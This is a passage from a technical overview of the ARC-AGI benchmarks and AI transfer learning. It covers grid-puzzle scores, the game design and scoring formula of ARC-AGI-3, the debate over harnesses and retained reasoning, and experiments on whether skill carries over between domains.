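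A few systems begin with almost no prior knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that starts from random values and trains on one puzzle at a time. It searches for the most compact description of the puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and it solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and revises an initial guess up to 16 times, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde got similar results by training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*).

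Large language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. Reasoning models write out possible rules, check them against the examples and start again when one fails. The amount they write varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (pieces of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

Developers can also manage the proposing and checking from outside the model, in what Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The surrounding software asks the model for a rule, written in English or as a program, and tests it on the examples. It then sends back the mistakes and asks for a better rule. On the puzzle with the stacked shapes, a loop might go like this:

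| Proposed rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every shape of the smallest size | Right | Wrong, leaves 3, 5, 4 | Wrong, leaves 4, 3 |
| Remove the two smallest shapes | Right | Right | Wrong, leaves 4 |
| Remove the top and bottom shapes | Right | Right | Right |

The loop stops when a rule fits all three examples, and the software applies that rule to the test grid. Without the third example, it would have stopped at the second rule and given the wrong answer, leaving the 6-cell and 7-cell shapes. Checking rules against the examples can eliminate bad ones but can't guarantee that the remaining rule is the one the puzzle's author intended.

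Refinement loops can improve scores a lot, but they also raise costs. One from the start-up Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A year later, competition entrants were running comparable systems offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several agents separately write and test programs, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

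### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The table lists the best or best-known results over time. The scores up to May 2025 are from Chollet and colleagues, those for late 2025 are from ARC Prize (2025), and those for June and November 2026 are from ARC Prize's *Results*. The latest competition result is from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | |
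| Early 2024 | Best system | 34% | |
| Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | |
| Late 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, high compute | 88% | |
| May 2025 | Released version of o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner (NVARC) | | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
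| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner (Yi-Chia Chen) | | 91.25% |

The competition scores come from the private sets and the commercial models' scores from the semi-private sets, so small differences between the two groups of scores mean little.

Making language models bigger did little by itself. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 reached only about 34 per cent. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and GPT-4 on similar but simpler puzzles. Scores jumped in late 2024, when systems began to adapt to each puzzle or reason about it at length. This was expensive at first. The o3 preview scored 88 per cent at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

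Scores then fell almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of o3 had solved half of the earlier puzzles but scored under 5 per cent on the new ones, a level Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. Scores rose again within a few months. By 25 December 2025, Poetiq had reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

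ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list since June 2026 share a score of 98.5 per cent. On the static grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent, while human participants averaged 66 per cent.

The December 2026 competition was a stricter test in some ways, because entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Four teams passed the grand prize target of 85 per cent on the private set, and they have released their systems for anyone to run. Entries could still use models trained beforehand. Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, used a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters.

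Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the public leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles. A model this small can apparently solve a good share of ARC-AGI-2 without the knowledge that large models gain from internet data, but it still scores far below them.

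### Familiarity with the format

Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, but the general format has been public since 2019. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as digits without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours, so its training data almost certainly included a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting to the format, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

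Beger and colleagues tested whether this familiarity affects scores. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles in two versions, one with the usual digits and one with each digit replaced by an arbitrary symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The puzzles were otherwise identical, but the model did substantially worse with symbols on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the usual score depends partly on familiar notation. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles. Another possible explanation is that models have seen far more grids of numbers than grids of punctuation marks.

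ARC Prize argues that the progress is still real, and that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from what they know. This seems right, since a model that knows 3 means green must still work out which shapes to remove. The public training puzzles are meant to teach the format, and the human participants also had a tutorial. But a person learns the format in minutes, while a model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. On Chollet's measure, that extra experience would lower the intelligence implied by a given score, though ARC Prize does not know how much it has helped the models.

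The organisers have responded by switching to interactive games in ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 competition was the last they planned to hold on ARC-AGI-2.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get the right answer for a reason that would fail elsewhere. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of easier puzzles to test for this. The set covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. A solver that understands a concept should be able to use it in all of its puzzles.

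Beger and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. For the original version of the stacked-shapes puzzle, the models proposed rules much like those in the refinement table. Claude said to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour code number, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest shapes, did not fit the examples.

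An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to choose the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

With text input and a medium amount of reasoning, o3 got 77 per cent of the test grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people. When it could also run Python code, it got about 76 per cent right, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for around 27 per cent of those correct answers. That share was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people.

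The human figure is uncertain because the rules behind another 19 per cent of people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference between people and the models. People more often wrote about shapes and objects, while the models wrote about cells, rows and values.

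The models' accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles were presented as images. Even with Python, o3 got only 29 per cent right, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the test grids, so it sometimes found the rule and still failed to produce the correct grid. Accuracy therefore understated the models' grasp of the concepts in image puzzles, although it had overstated it in text puzzles.

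One objection is that people might also use numerical shortcuts if they received rows of digits instead of pictures. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that a high score on the digit version doesn't show human-like abstraction, regardless of how people would behave. They also don't consider an unintended rule incorrect if it fits the examples.

These results are for models from 2025, and the newest ones may differ. A shortcut like Gemini's loses marks whenever it fails on the test grid, so a model that scores 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 can't often be relying on rules that fail there. Its rules could still fail when the notation or the setting changes, as the experiment with symbols suggests.

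*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tests each rule more times. It uses 1,600 newly generated puzzles on the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17 per cent.

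The model seems to have a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or trouble carrying out the right one, for many others. If it either had the rule and applied it perfectly or didn't have it at all, those last two figures would be the same. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. The actual result falls between these two cases. Faulty puzzles are probably not the main cause of the failures, because Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand and the tested models between them solved all ten grids in 68.88 per cent of puzzles.

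Qwen3.5-27B scored highest on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and lowest on counting (33 per cent). It is a fairly small model that anyone can download, and even its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 42.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, less than half of GPT-6.2's score. The inconsistency that Mondorf and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller in the best models.

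Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity after it had processed the examples, to check whether puzzles that need the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity. In the middle layers, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73.4 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The figure was still 71.6 per cent when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, but it was lower, at 64.5 per cent, when they grouped puzzles by broader concepts such as "inside and outside". So the model seems to represent something that different puzzles have in common, mostly at the level of operations. They have not shown that the model uses these representations to reach its answers, and they suggest altering the activity to see whether the answers change.

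## Can a machine learn an unfamiliar game without instructions?

An ARC grid puzzle comes with all the examples the solver needs, but in most unfamiliar situations people have to gather the evidence themselves and decide what to aim for. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI can do this, using small video games with no instructions or stated goal. When it released the test in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent. In November a commercial model scored 100 per cent, but only with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

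### What the player has to work out

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. ARC Prize tells models which actions are available and that they should try to win, but not the rules or what winning involves.

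Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe a public game in which the player can rewind, which creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's previous path. To get through, the player has to plan one run so that its ghost will hold a switch open during the next. A newcomer to this game needs all four of the abilities that ARC Prize set out to test:

- Exploration is trying things out to get information, such as pressing a key to see what moves.
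- Modelling is turning the results into rules that predict what will happen next, for example that the ghost always follows the earlier path.
- Goal-setting is working out what would count as winning, with little feedback except that a new level starts when the old one ends.
- Planning and execution is finding a series of moves that reaches the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

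Each public game has six to ten levels. The first is a tutorial that can sometimes be won by luck; in one game, random play wins it about once in 355 attempts. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, and the designers checked that a million random moves did not beat these levels.

Like the grid puzzles, the games draw only on core knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the designers' rough test of whether two games were really different. If one program could solve both games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

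The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize designed them this way to avoid the overfitting it had seen with the grid puzzles. A high score on the public games is therefore weaker evidence of generality than the same score on the private ones.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores each level by how many actions the player needed compared with people. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took, the level's score is

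*S* = min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15).

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent for the level and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. If the ratio were not squared, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50 per cent, which ARC Prize thought too generous. The cap of 115 per cent stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, and saving more actions does not raise its score.

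Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The table uses an imaginary game with five levels and a baseline of 10 actions on each.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 5 | 115% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | not finished | 0% | 0% |
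| *Total* | | | | *27.7%* |

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that never finishes level 5 can score at most 10/15, or 67 per cent, however quickly it plays the others. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

A score of 50 per cent can therefore mean quite different things. An agent can get it by finishing every level with 41 per cent more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline in half the games and finishing no levels in the rest. In official runs, ARC Prize stops the agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a finished level is worth at least 4 per cent.

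The number of actions is a simple stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's definition of intelligence, since each action gives the player a little more information about the game. It excludes computation, so reasoning and running code don't add to the count unless they change something in the game. This exclusion matters a great deal for the systems that do best.

### How well people play

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions, for about the same pay as in its ARC-AGI-2 study. Participants had one attempt at each game they played and had never seen it before. The benchmark paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people finished every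 level.

Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games again refers to a panel as a whole, not a typical person. All ten people who tried one public game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Across the 25 public games, participants finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on these games. A model that scores 100 per cent does much better than most people who took the test.

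ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It later switched to the median player, partly because luck could affect results. In at least one level, players had to make an uninformed choice that could rule out the shortest solution. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap on level scores from 100 to 115 per cent so that a poor result on one level would not pull down the score of an otherwise excellent game too much. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

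The new baseline is still fairly demanding because it is the median of only the players who completed the level. Players who get stuck early don't affect the baselines for later levels, which carry the most weight.

### From 0.5 to 100 per cent

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only what it writes in its visible replies. The provider adapter uses the model provider's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

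| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch score comes from the benchmark paper, and the scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the later standard scores, which ARC Prize released in December. The 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's list of results. ARC Prize does not name the harness there, but a score so far above 81.2 per cent presumably came from the adapter.

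Skill at the static puzzles did not guarantee success at the games. On the same list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than the average human participant, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent respectively. Exploring and choosing goals seem to require something the grid puzzles don't test, though different amounts of training on similar games could also explain part of the gap.

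In July, Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record, which ARC Prize credited to stronger logical reasoning. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and so could have trained it on games of the same kind. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

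Ning thought this pattern fitted training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the first puzzle may not have tested novelty and that the second could be an isolated failure. The older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Two puzzles can't settle this, but the smaller improvement across Witness as a whole is better evidence that part of the jump was specific to the benchmark. Ning agrees that some of the improvement was broader.

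Systems that run offline on modest hardware also improved. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions were likely to change the screen and trying those. Tufa Labs came first in the 2026 competition with 72.56 per cent, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry, which ran for nine hours on one graphics card, scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about a game with short bursts of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas.

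### How GPT-6 Astra played

GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games. Instead, leading models tended either to fail a game or, once they understood how it worked, to play it about as efficiently as a person.

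Astra tracked the games in a compact notation it invented while playing. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the line records three changes to make in order. In another game, it noted the turn number, its coordinates, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra, but ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were more precise and held more information for their length.

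Astra used experience efficiently, which is what the benchmark measures, but it cost much more per game than a person did. Its score of 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 in computing for 55 games, or around $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The dispute over memory between moves

OpenAI's engineers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent. After studying its attempts, they blamed two features of ARC Prize's harness.

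The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on every turn.

The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 screens, while one level can take 50 actions.

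OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that a benchmark score always reflects choices about settings and software, and that testers should use the settings customers use.

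The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5, which was tested on the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones when the same harness was used for both.

ARC Prize kept its setup minimal so that every provider's model would face the same conditions, and because it believes that a future AGI should be able to win these games without special help. Its main worry was that developers could put their own understanding of the games into a harness. The score would then partly measure the developers' intelligence, as with Deep Blue.

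ARC Prize had evidence for this worry from early tests. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness that ARC Prize deliberately filled with human knowledge scores 95.3 per cent on the public games, while a general-purpose agent with memory and code tools scores 5.2 per cent.

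OpenAI's two settings are a different kind of help because they contain no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepted this in his reply. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if all of a provider's customers could use them. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers could make scores less comparable, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results under both harnesses and said it would keep doing so.

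The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* then objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of a score that fell to 62.7 per cent in the benchmark's own software. The headline overstates the case, because the adapter keeps a written record of the model's observations and reasoning but gives no hints about the rules or which moves to try. People in the human study had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In that respect the adapter is closer to the human test than the standard harness is, although a written record is more reliable than human memory.

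Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this reading:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, the score mostly rises with the reasoning setting, as would be expected if the model lost its thoughts after every move and had to think harder each time to compensate. With the adapter, the setting hardly matters. Even with no extended reasoning, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points, so keeping a usable history of the game probably mattered as well as keeping hidden thoughts. Across the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter also made it about 3.7 times as fast and halved the amount of text it processed.

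The standard harness still measures a useful ability, which is taking good notes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent under it, so a model can do well on notes alone if it knows what to write down. This helps whenever an agent has to hand over its work or return to it much later. But note-taking is only one part of learning a new game, and it can change how models rank. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness but trails it by two points with the adapter.

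### Writing the rules as a program

Some harnesses give an agent much more than memory. Schema, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, makes the agent write the rules of each game as a program that predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. A checking tool runs the program on every move the agent has recorded and reports where the predictions were wrong.

Suppose that pressing a key moves a red block one cell to the right. The agent writes a program with that rule. A few moves later, the block fails to move because a grey cell is in the way, and the checking tool finds the mismatch. The agent adds the rule that grey cells stop the block. Once the program reproduces the whole history, Schema can use it to search for a route to the goal, trying every single move, then every sequence of two, and so on. The agent plays only the winning sequence in the real game.

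This is similar to the program search that solved grid puzzles, except that the agent has to collect its own examples and guess the goal. It also suits the scoring rule well, because the agent can try thousands of moves inside its program without using any actions in the game.

PRO-LONG, from the same Duke group as the earlier harness, is simpler. It records every screen, every action and the agent's stated plan in one log file, which the agent can search with code, for instance to find every move that changed the score. It doesn't summarise or delete anything, because a summary might leave out a detail that turns out to matter a hundred moves later. PRO-LONG's instructions to the agent are about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for WorldModeler, another system that makes the agent write the rules as a program.

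Fox and colleagues compared these approaches on the public games with a limit of 500 actions per game. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2 per cent and WorldModeler 45.1 per cent, but WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many tokens. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4 per cent, the best public result for that model. Under ARC Prize's harness, neither model had scored above 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games.

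Most of that gain can't come from the log alone. Fox and colleagues also tested the same coding agents without the log and found that it added 15.7 to 21 points, depending on the model. The agents without it therefore scored somewhere in the 20s, so the ability to write files and run code was already making a large difference. Extra tools for taking notes added little once the agent had the full log. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs similarly found that tools made by hand for the games hurt performance and that better base models helped.

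Agents often write the rules as a program even when nobody tells them to. While playing with PRO-LONG, Claude Fable 5 built a simulator of one game, replayed its recorded moves in the simulator and corrected a rule that gave the wrong result. ARC Prize saw the same behavior when it ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG on a maze game with guards. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols and one that checked its predictions against the screen.

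### Does the ability belong to the model or the system?

Both the model and the harness affect the score. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in eight months, so the models themselves became much better at this kind of task. Changing only the harness raised Gemini 4 Argon's score from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent. No neutral harness exists that would reveal the model's own ability, because even the most basic one determines what the model can see of the past.

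It seems more useful to ask what the harness supplies. If it supplies only memory, as the provider adapter does, most of the credit for working out the game belongs to the model. If it supplies a code interpreter, the score reflects the model and its tools together. ARC Prize says the PRO-LONG results should be read this way, and notes that the human participants had no such tools. If the harness contains a strategy for the games, some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it.

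One way to detect the last case is to try the harness on a very different task. Fox and colleagues did this with NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 actions. When an agent kept its PRO-LONG log across five successive games, it scored up to 2.2 times as high as it did without the log. This is good evidence that the method works beyond ARC-AGI-3, but weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because models know a lot about NetHack from their training.

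ARC Prize also predicted in the benchmark paper that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would become part of commercial models. Its example was chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1. For people who use a model through a product that includes retained reasoning and compaction, the score with the adapter is more informative.

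### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules without chance, and have a definite end. Real situations often have none of these properties. A manager who takes over a struggling shop, for instance, can't start over and may never learn whether another plan would have worked better.

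This is a substantial limitation, but the result still undermines ARC Prize's argument in the benchmark paper that the reasoning of language models remained tied to domains where they had extensive knowledge and training. Several models now learn the private games in fewer actions than the people in the study, even though those games use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. Training on similar games may have helped, but its benefits would have had to carry over to a wide range of unfamiliar rules.

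The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to launch in the first quarter of 2027. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the player only has to discover a rule that a designer invented. According to Faisal, the new test will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require the test-taker to come up with a new idea.

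## Does skill learned in one domain carry over to another?

A model may learn the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly because of what it learned from similar games, from mathematics and programming, or from something else. To find out which, researchers have to control what a model trains on and then test it on something different. In such experiments, training language models on one subject has often raised their scores in others. It has also lowered some scores, and part of the improvement has simpler explanations than transfer.

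### Measures and controls

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list several ways in which earlier training can help a system that learns by trial and error. The system may perform better at the start of the new task, which they call a jumpstart, reach a set level of performance sooner, or level off at a higher one. A system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, for instance if it starts well but levels off below one that learned from scratch.

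Suppose a program needs 1,000 practice episodes to reach a set score in a tennis game, but only 400 if it has already learned a squash game. Some of the 600 saved episodes may be due to squash in particular, and some to basics that any game might teach, such as that pressing keys moves things on the screen. To separate the two, a researcher can give another copy of the program the same amount of practice in an unrelated maze game. If that copy then needs 900 episodes to reach the tennis score, 100 of the 600 saved episodes come from practice in general and 500 from squash. The researcher needs to run each version several times, because luck has a large effect on learning by trial and error.

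Learning squash first may also take more episodes than it saves on tennis. If the program spent 700 episodes on squash, it needed 1,100 in total, more than if it had started with tennis. Taylor and Stone would count the 700 if the trainer set squash only as preparation, but not if the question is how well the program reuses what it already knows.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define two further measures for systems that learn *T* tasks one after another. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the accuracy on task *j* just after the system has learned task *i*, and let *b*(*j*) be its accuracy on task *j* before any training. Then

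forward transfer = Σ (*R*(*i* − 1, *i*) − *b*(*i*)) / (*T* − 1), summed over *i* from 2 to *T*, and

backward transfer = Σ (*R*(*T*, *i*) − *R*(*i*, *i*)) / (*T* − 1), summed over *i* from 1 to *T* − 1.

Forward transfer is the effect of learning a task on tasks the system has yet to practise, and backward transfer is the effect on tasks it learned earlier. If training on algebra raises a model's chemistry score from 20 to 30 per cent, forward transfer is 10 points. If later training on chemistry lowers its algebra score from 80 to 65 per cent, backward transfer is −15 points. Researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits at 20 different angles, one angle at a time. The more it practised each angle, the more it forgot of the earlier ones. Backward transfer was −8 points with one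 pass through each set of examples and −40 points with five.

### Unseen games and worlds

Games are convenient for testing transfer because researchers can keep some games or levels hidden during training. In the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, each entrant submitted a single program to play simple arcade games its author had never seen. In the main track, the program had 40 milliseconds to simulate possible moves and choose one. The first winner succeeded in about half of its runs on ten hidden games. The best entries mostly searched through possible moves and carried nothing over from one game to the next, so the competition tested versatility more than transfer.

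Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, tests near transfer with 16 games whose levels are randomly generated. It uses separate levels for training and testing (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026, *GlyphBench*). Agents trained on only a few hundred levels often did much worse on new ones. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

The Animal-AI competition of 2019 took its tasks from research on animal intelligence. Agents had to find food in a simulated arena, sometimes by going round a barrier or remembering food that had rolled out of sight. Entrants could train their agents in the arena but did not see the tests. A later study gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the best agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were clearly better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects.

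DeepMind tried to get broader transfer by making training much more varied. Its 2021 XLand agents trained on about 700,000 games in a simulated 3D world and made at least some progress on nearly all the held-out tasks, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag. Its 2023 adaptive agent, AdA, got several attempts at each new task, remembered the earlier ones, and improved about as quickly as people did. But the tests used the same kind of world, objects and physics as the training, so these results show transfer across a large family of related tasks and provide little evidence of transfer outside it.

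*SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, tests an agent in commercial video games that were not designed for testing AI. The agent sees the screen, controls a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "gather wood". The team trained it from a Gemini model, first on recorded human play and then by trial and error. They also tried it in games left out of the training, and measured success rates in two of them, Minecraft and the 2024 Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in both games, and succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task.

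People who had played video games, but not Minecraft or ASKA, succeeded at their first attempt on about 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA 2 team thinks its agent is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

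SIMA 2 may also have learned a lot about Minecraft from the text and images in Gemini's original training. Such knowledge is not enough to play well. Without the extra training, two Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the ten training environments. Testing the same two models in ASKA would show more directly how much practice in the other games had helped there.

The game training also left SIMA 2 with lower scores than the original Gemini model, by 8.4 per cent in programming, 15.4 per cent in maths and 19.5 per cent in science. The team calls this a minor regression, but a drop of nearly a fifth in science seems substantial, especially as the team had mixed general material into the training to prevent such losses.

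*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of games. The team used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. In the study, 106 people played ten games for two minutes each. Seven AI models got the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second to give them time to compute their next actions. The best model scored 8.5 per cent of the human median, and the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

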